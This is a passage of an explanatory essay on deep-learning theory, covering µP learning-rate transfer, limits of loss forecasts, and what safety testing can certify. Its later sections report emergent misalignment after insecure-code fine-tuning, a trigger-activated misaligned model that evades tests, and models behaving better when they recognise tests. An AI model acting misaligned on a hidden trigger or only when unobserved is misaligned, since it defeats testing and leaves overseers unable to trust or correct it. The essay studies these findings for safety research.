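One of the 2022 experiments trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers to classify CIFAR10 images. In the standard setup, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold as the width rose from 256 to 8,192 neurons, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly in the widest. With µP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

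Yang and colleagues then copied settings between language models. With settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights, they beat the published results of BERT-large, which has 350 million. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With settings tuned on a 40-million-weight model, they beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run.

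Many developers of open language models have since used variants of µP, according to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that Grok-2's configuration files suggest its developers did the same, and that the GPT-4 report cites a key paper on the method. Results have been mixed, though. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) lists several studies in which µP worked less well for language or image-generating models.

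### Why copying the settings works

In 2022, the explanation for why the best settings stabilize under µP was partly guesswork. µP is the only scaling rule that lets every layer keep learning features as the width goes to infinity, so it seemed natural that the best settings would approach fixed values too. Hayou gave the first proof that the best learning rate under µP approaches a fixed value above zero, for linear networks of any depth. For a single training example whose inputs have an average square of 1, the best rate for the first step approaches 1/L, where L is the number of trained layers. In the standard setup, the best rate goes to zero.

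But copying settings saves money only if the best learning rate settles quickly as networks get wider. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how quickly it must settle. A learning rate that differs from the best value by a small amount b raises the loss by about b². Suppose a network of width 100 has a loss 0.01 higher than an infinitely wide one. If their best learning rates differ by 0.01, copying the narrow network's rate to a very wide network raises the wide network's loss by only about 0.0001. If they differ by 0.1, copying raises it by about 0.01, which is as large as the gap between the narrow and infinitely wide networks. If the two amounts remain similar as width grows, copying has no lasting advantage over tuning one model directly.

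µP doesn't guarantee the good case. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on random inputs for which the answer depended on only a few directions. The learning rate that was best up to a width of 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks.

They suspect that language models are easier because most of the fall in their loss comes from a few directions in the space of weights, which behave almost the same at every width and largely determine the best learning rate. The other directions help more as networks get wider, but barely affect the best rate. Measurements on transformers of different widths fit this account, at least with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. With a newer method, Muon, the fall in loss was spread over many more directions.

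µP is based on the assumption that when a layer becomes 16 times wider, each update should be 4 times smaller relative to the weights, because updates line up with the layer's inputs and random weights don't. Kosson and colleagues found that in real language models this assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, updates should have the same relative size at every width.

Weight decay corrects this. With Adam and weight decay of strength λ, the relative size of updates eventually becomes proportional to √(ηλ). For a layer 16 times wider, µP divides η by 16, which makes the updates 4 times too small. If engineers also multiply λ by 16, ηλ stays the same and so does the relative size of the updates. Several groups had already found that copying worked best when λ was scaled this way, apparently without noticing that the scaling cancels µP's rule for most of training.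 *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites evidence that µP helps mainly early in training. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace µP with a more gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

The most useful result of whole-network theory works partly for reasons the theory didn't include. But the theory gave engineers the aim of keeping each training step's effect on a layer's output steady across network widths, and Kosson and colleagues still think this aim is right.

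### Progress by trial and error

Theory has contributed much less than trial and error. Simon and colleagues credit much of the past decade's rapid progress to shared benchmarks, which let researchers try many ideas and keep whatever scored best. Theory has sometimes refined rules that engineers already used. One such rule was to multiply the learning rate by four when processing four times as many examples per step. Theorists explained why this works for ordinary gradient descent, and argued that for methods like Adam the learning rate should only double.

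Simon and colleagues also count some theoretically motivated training methods as successes. But they list the question of why Adam and Muon consistently beat plain gradient descent on language models as an open problem. Engineers could use these optimizers without an explanation because they could measure the improvement.

### What a predicted loss leaves out

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can barely change even when what a model can do changes a lot. Suppose that one word-piece in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model with an overall loss of 2.5 has a loss of 5 on those answers. If it learned to do the sums perfectly, its overall loss would fall by only 0.005. By the scaling law above, about 4% more compute would lower the loss by the same amount. We therefore can't tell from a forecast of the loss whether the next model will be able to add.

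It is even less informative about a model's dispositions. Betley and colleagues found an example by accident, which they first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and in the worst case they saw it in about half of the answers.

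When the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

OpenAI researchers proposed a cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. So training on the flawed code probably strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned to represent.

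This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it came from interpretability, and only after emergent misalignment had surprised researchers. It also doesn't let us predict which other narrow training tasks will have broad effects. Simon and colleagues would put a model's personality and goals under the "psychology" of deep learning, the level furthest from their own theory of training. Even if they could predict every scaling exponent, they might not have predicted emergent misalignment.

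### What testing can certify

If theory can't predict such behaviour, developers can still test for it. Suppose a model passes a million independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. In general, passing N tests gives an upper limit of about 3/N at the same confidence.

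A failure rate limit of 3 in a million still allows up to 3,000 failures a day if people send a model a billion requests a day. To lower the limit to one in a billion, testers would need three billion tests without a failure.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Betley and colleagues made a version of their model that was misaligned only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so it could pass a million tests without it. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately. And as we saw with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some models can recognise tests and behave better during them.

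Safety claims therefore need very different kinds of support.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests get a dangerous answer | About 300,000 clean tests on a random sample of ordinary requests |
| The new version makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the old one | A large enough test of both on the same requests |
| The model cannot reach the internet from its test environment | Checks on the environment, whatever the model computes |
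| Fewer than one request in a trillion gets a dangerous answer | About three trillion clean tests, or a reliable estimate from the weights |
| No possible request gets a dangerous answer | A proof that covers every input |
| The model will behave equally well after more training, or when it thinks nobody is checking | Knowledge of what causes the good behaviour and whether that cause will persist |

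Developers can support many useful claims without a theory of what the network computes. Theory becomes important when a claim covers events too rare to sample, every possible input, or conditions that testers can't reproduce. ARC is trying to deal with the rare events through mechanistic estimates. Pragmatic tools such as steering vectors can show that a model behaves worse when it doesn't think it is being tested, but finding no such difference wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

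A theory would need testing too. Its advantage is that it could predict when results from one setting carry over to another, as µP does for learning rates. We might similarly hope to show that a safety property of small models will hold in large ones. The networks whose best learning rate changed beyond a width of 8,192 show that a pattern that has held so far may fail at larger sizes.

Simon and colleagues also argue that theory would help governments, which will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. A theory might identify the quantities that rules should refer to. For now, regulators mostly have to rely on things developers can already measure, such as compute and test scores.

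The same theory would help people build more powerful systems. When a reader raised this worry, Becker-Kahn conceded that it was basically sound, because insights into how networks work can be used for good or bad. µP is a clear example, since it has mainly made large models cheaper to develop. Becker-Kahn's partial answer was that people trying to build stronger AI take little notice of slow, academic work of this kind, though that is less reassuring if AI makes the work faster.

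### Does AI make theory cheap?

Becker-Kahn expected a general theory to take many experienced mathematicians many years, but AI has weakened that assumption. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open math problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved in November.

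The cost is also low for research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $10,000 per result.

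AI could soon make theorems about neural networks easy to prove once someone has stated them. One candidate might be an extension of Hayou's result from linear networks to the nonlinear ones engineers use. But much of the theory of neural networks doesn't yet have the precise statements that the famous open problems came with. Researchers haven't agreed on what a feature is, for example, so there is no theorem about features in general for an AI to prove. A proof also doesn't establish whether its assumptions hold in a real language model. Kosson and colleagues had to train models and measure them to find out where µP's assumptions failed.

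AI can help with this work too. AI agents wrote the descriptions of neurons that Tigges and colleagues tested, and they can run experiments on networks much faster than people can. So AI will probably make every stage easier, but proofs may become easy to produce well before anyone knows which definitions are worth using.

### Why people would still need to read it

Simon and colleagues argue that human overseers need a theory they can follow, even if AI systems can produce one and understand it for us. They reason that safety requires some human oversight unless we trust AI systems to police themselves. If overseers can't follow the theory, the system we want to check might also be the only one able to judge the evidence.

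Mathematicians already face a version of this problem. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's proofs could use them for new purposes, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless we are happy to leave both the understanding and its uses to AI. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports a similar warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that proofs may start to arrive faster than people can review them.

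People don't have to read every line of a proof, though, because a small, trusted program can check one that is too long for anyone to follow. This is why ARC can accept explanations that no person understands. But the program checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People still have to decide whether "dangerous" is defined correctly, whether the inputs include the ones that attackers will try, and whether the assumptions are true of the model in use, so they need to be able to read the definitions and assumptions. Kosson and colleagues could find the flaw in µP because its main assumption was simple enough to write down and measure.
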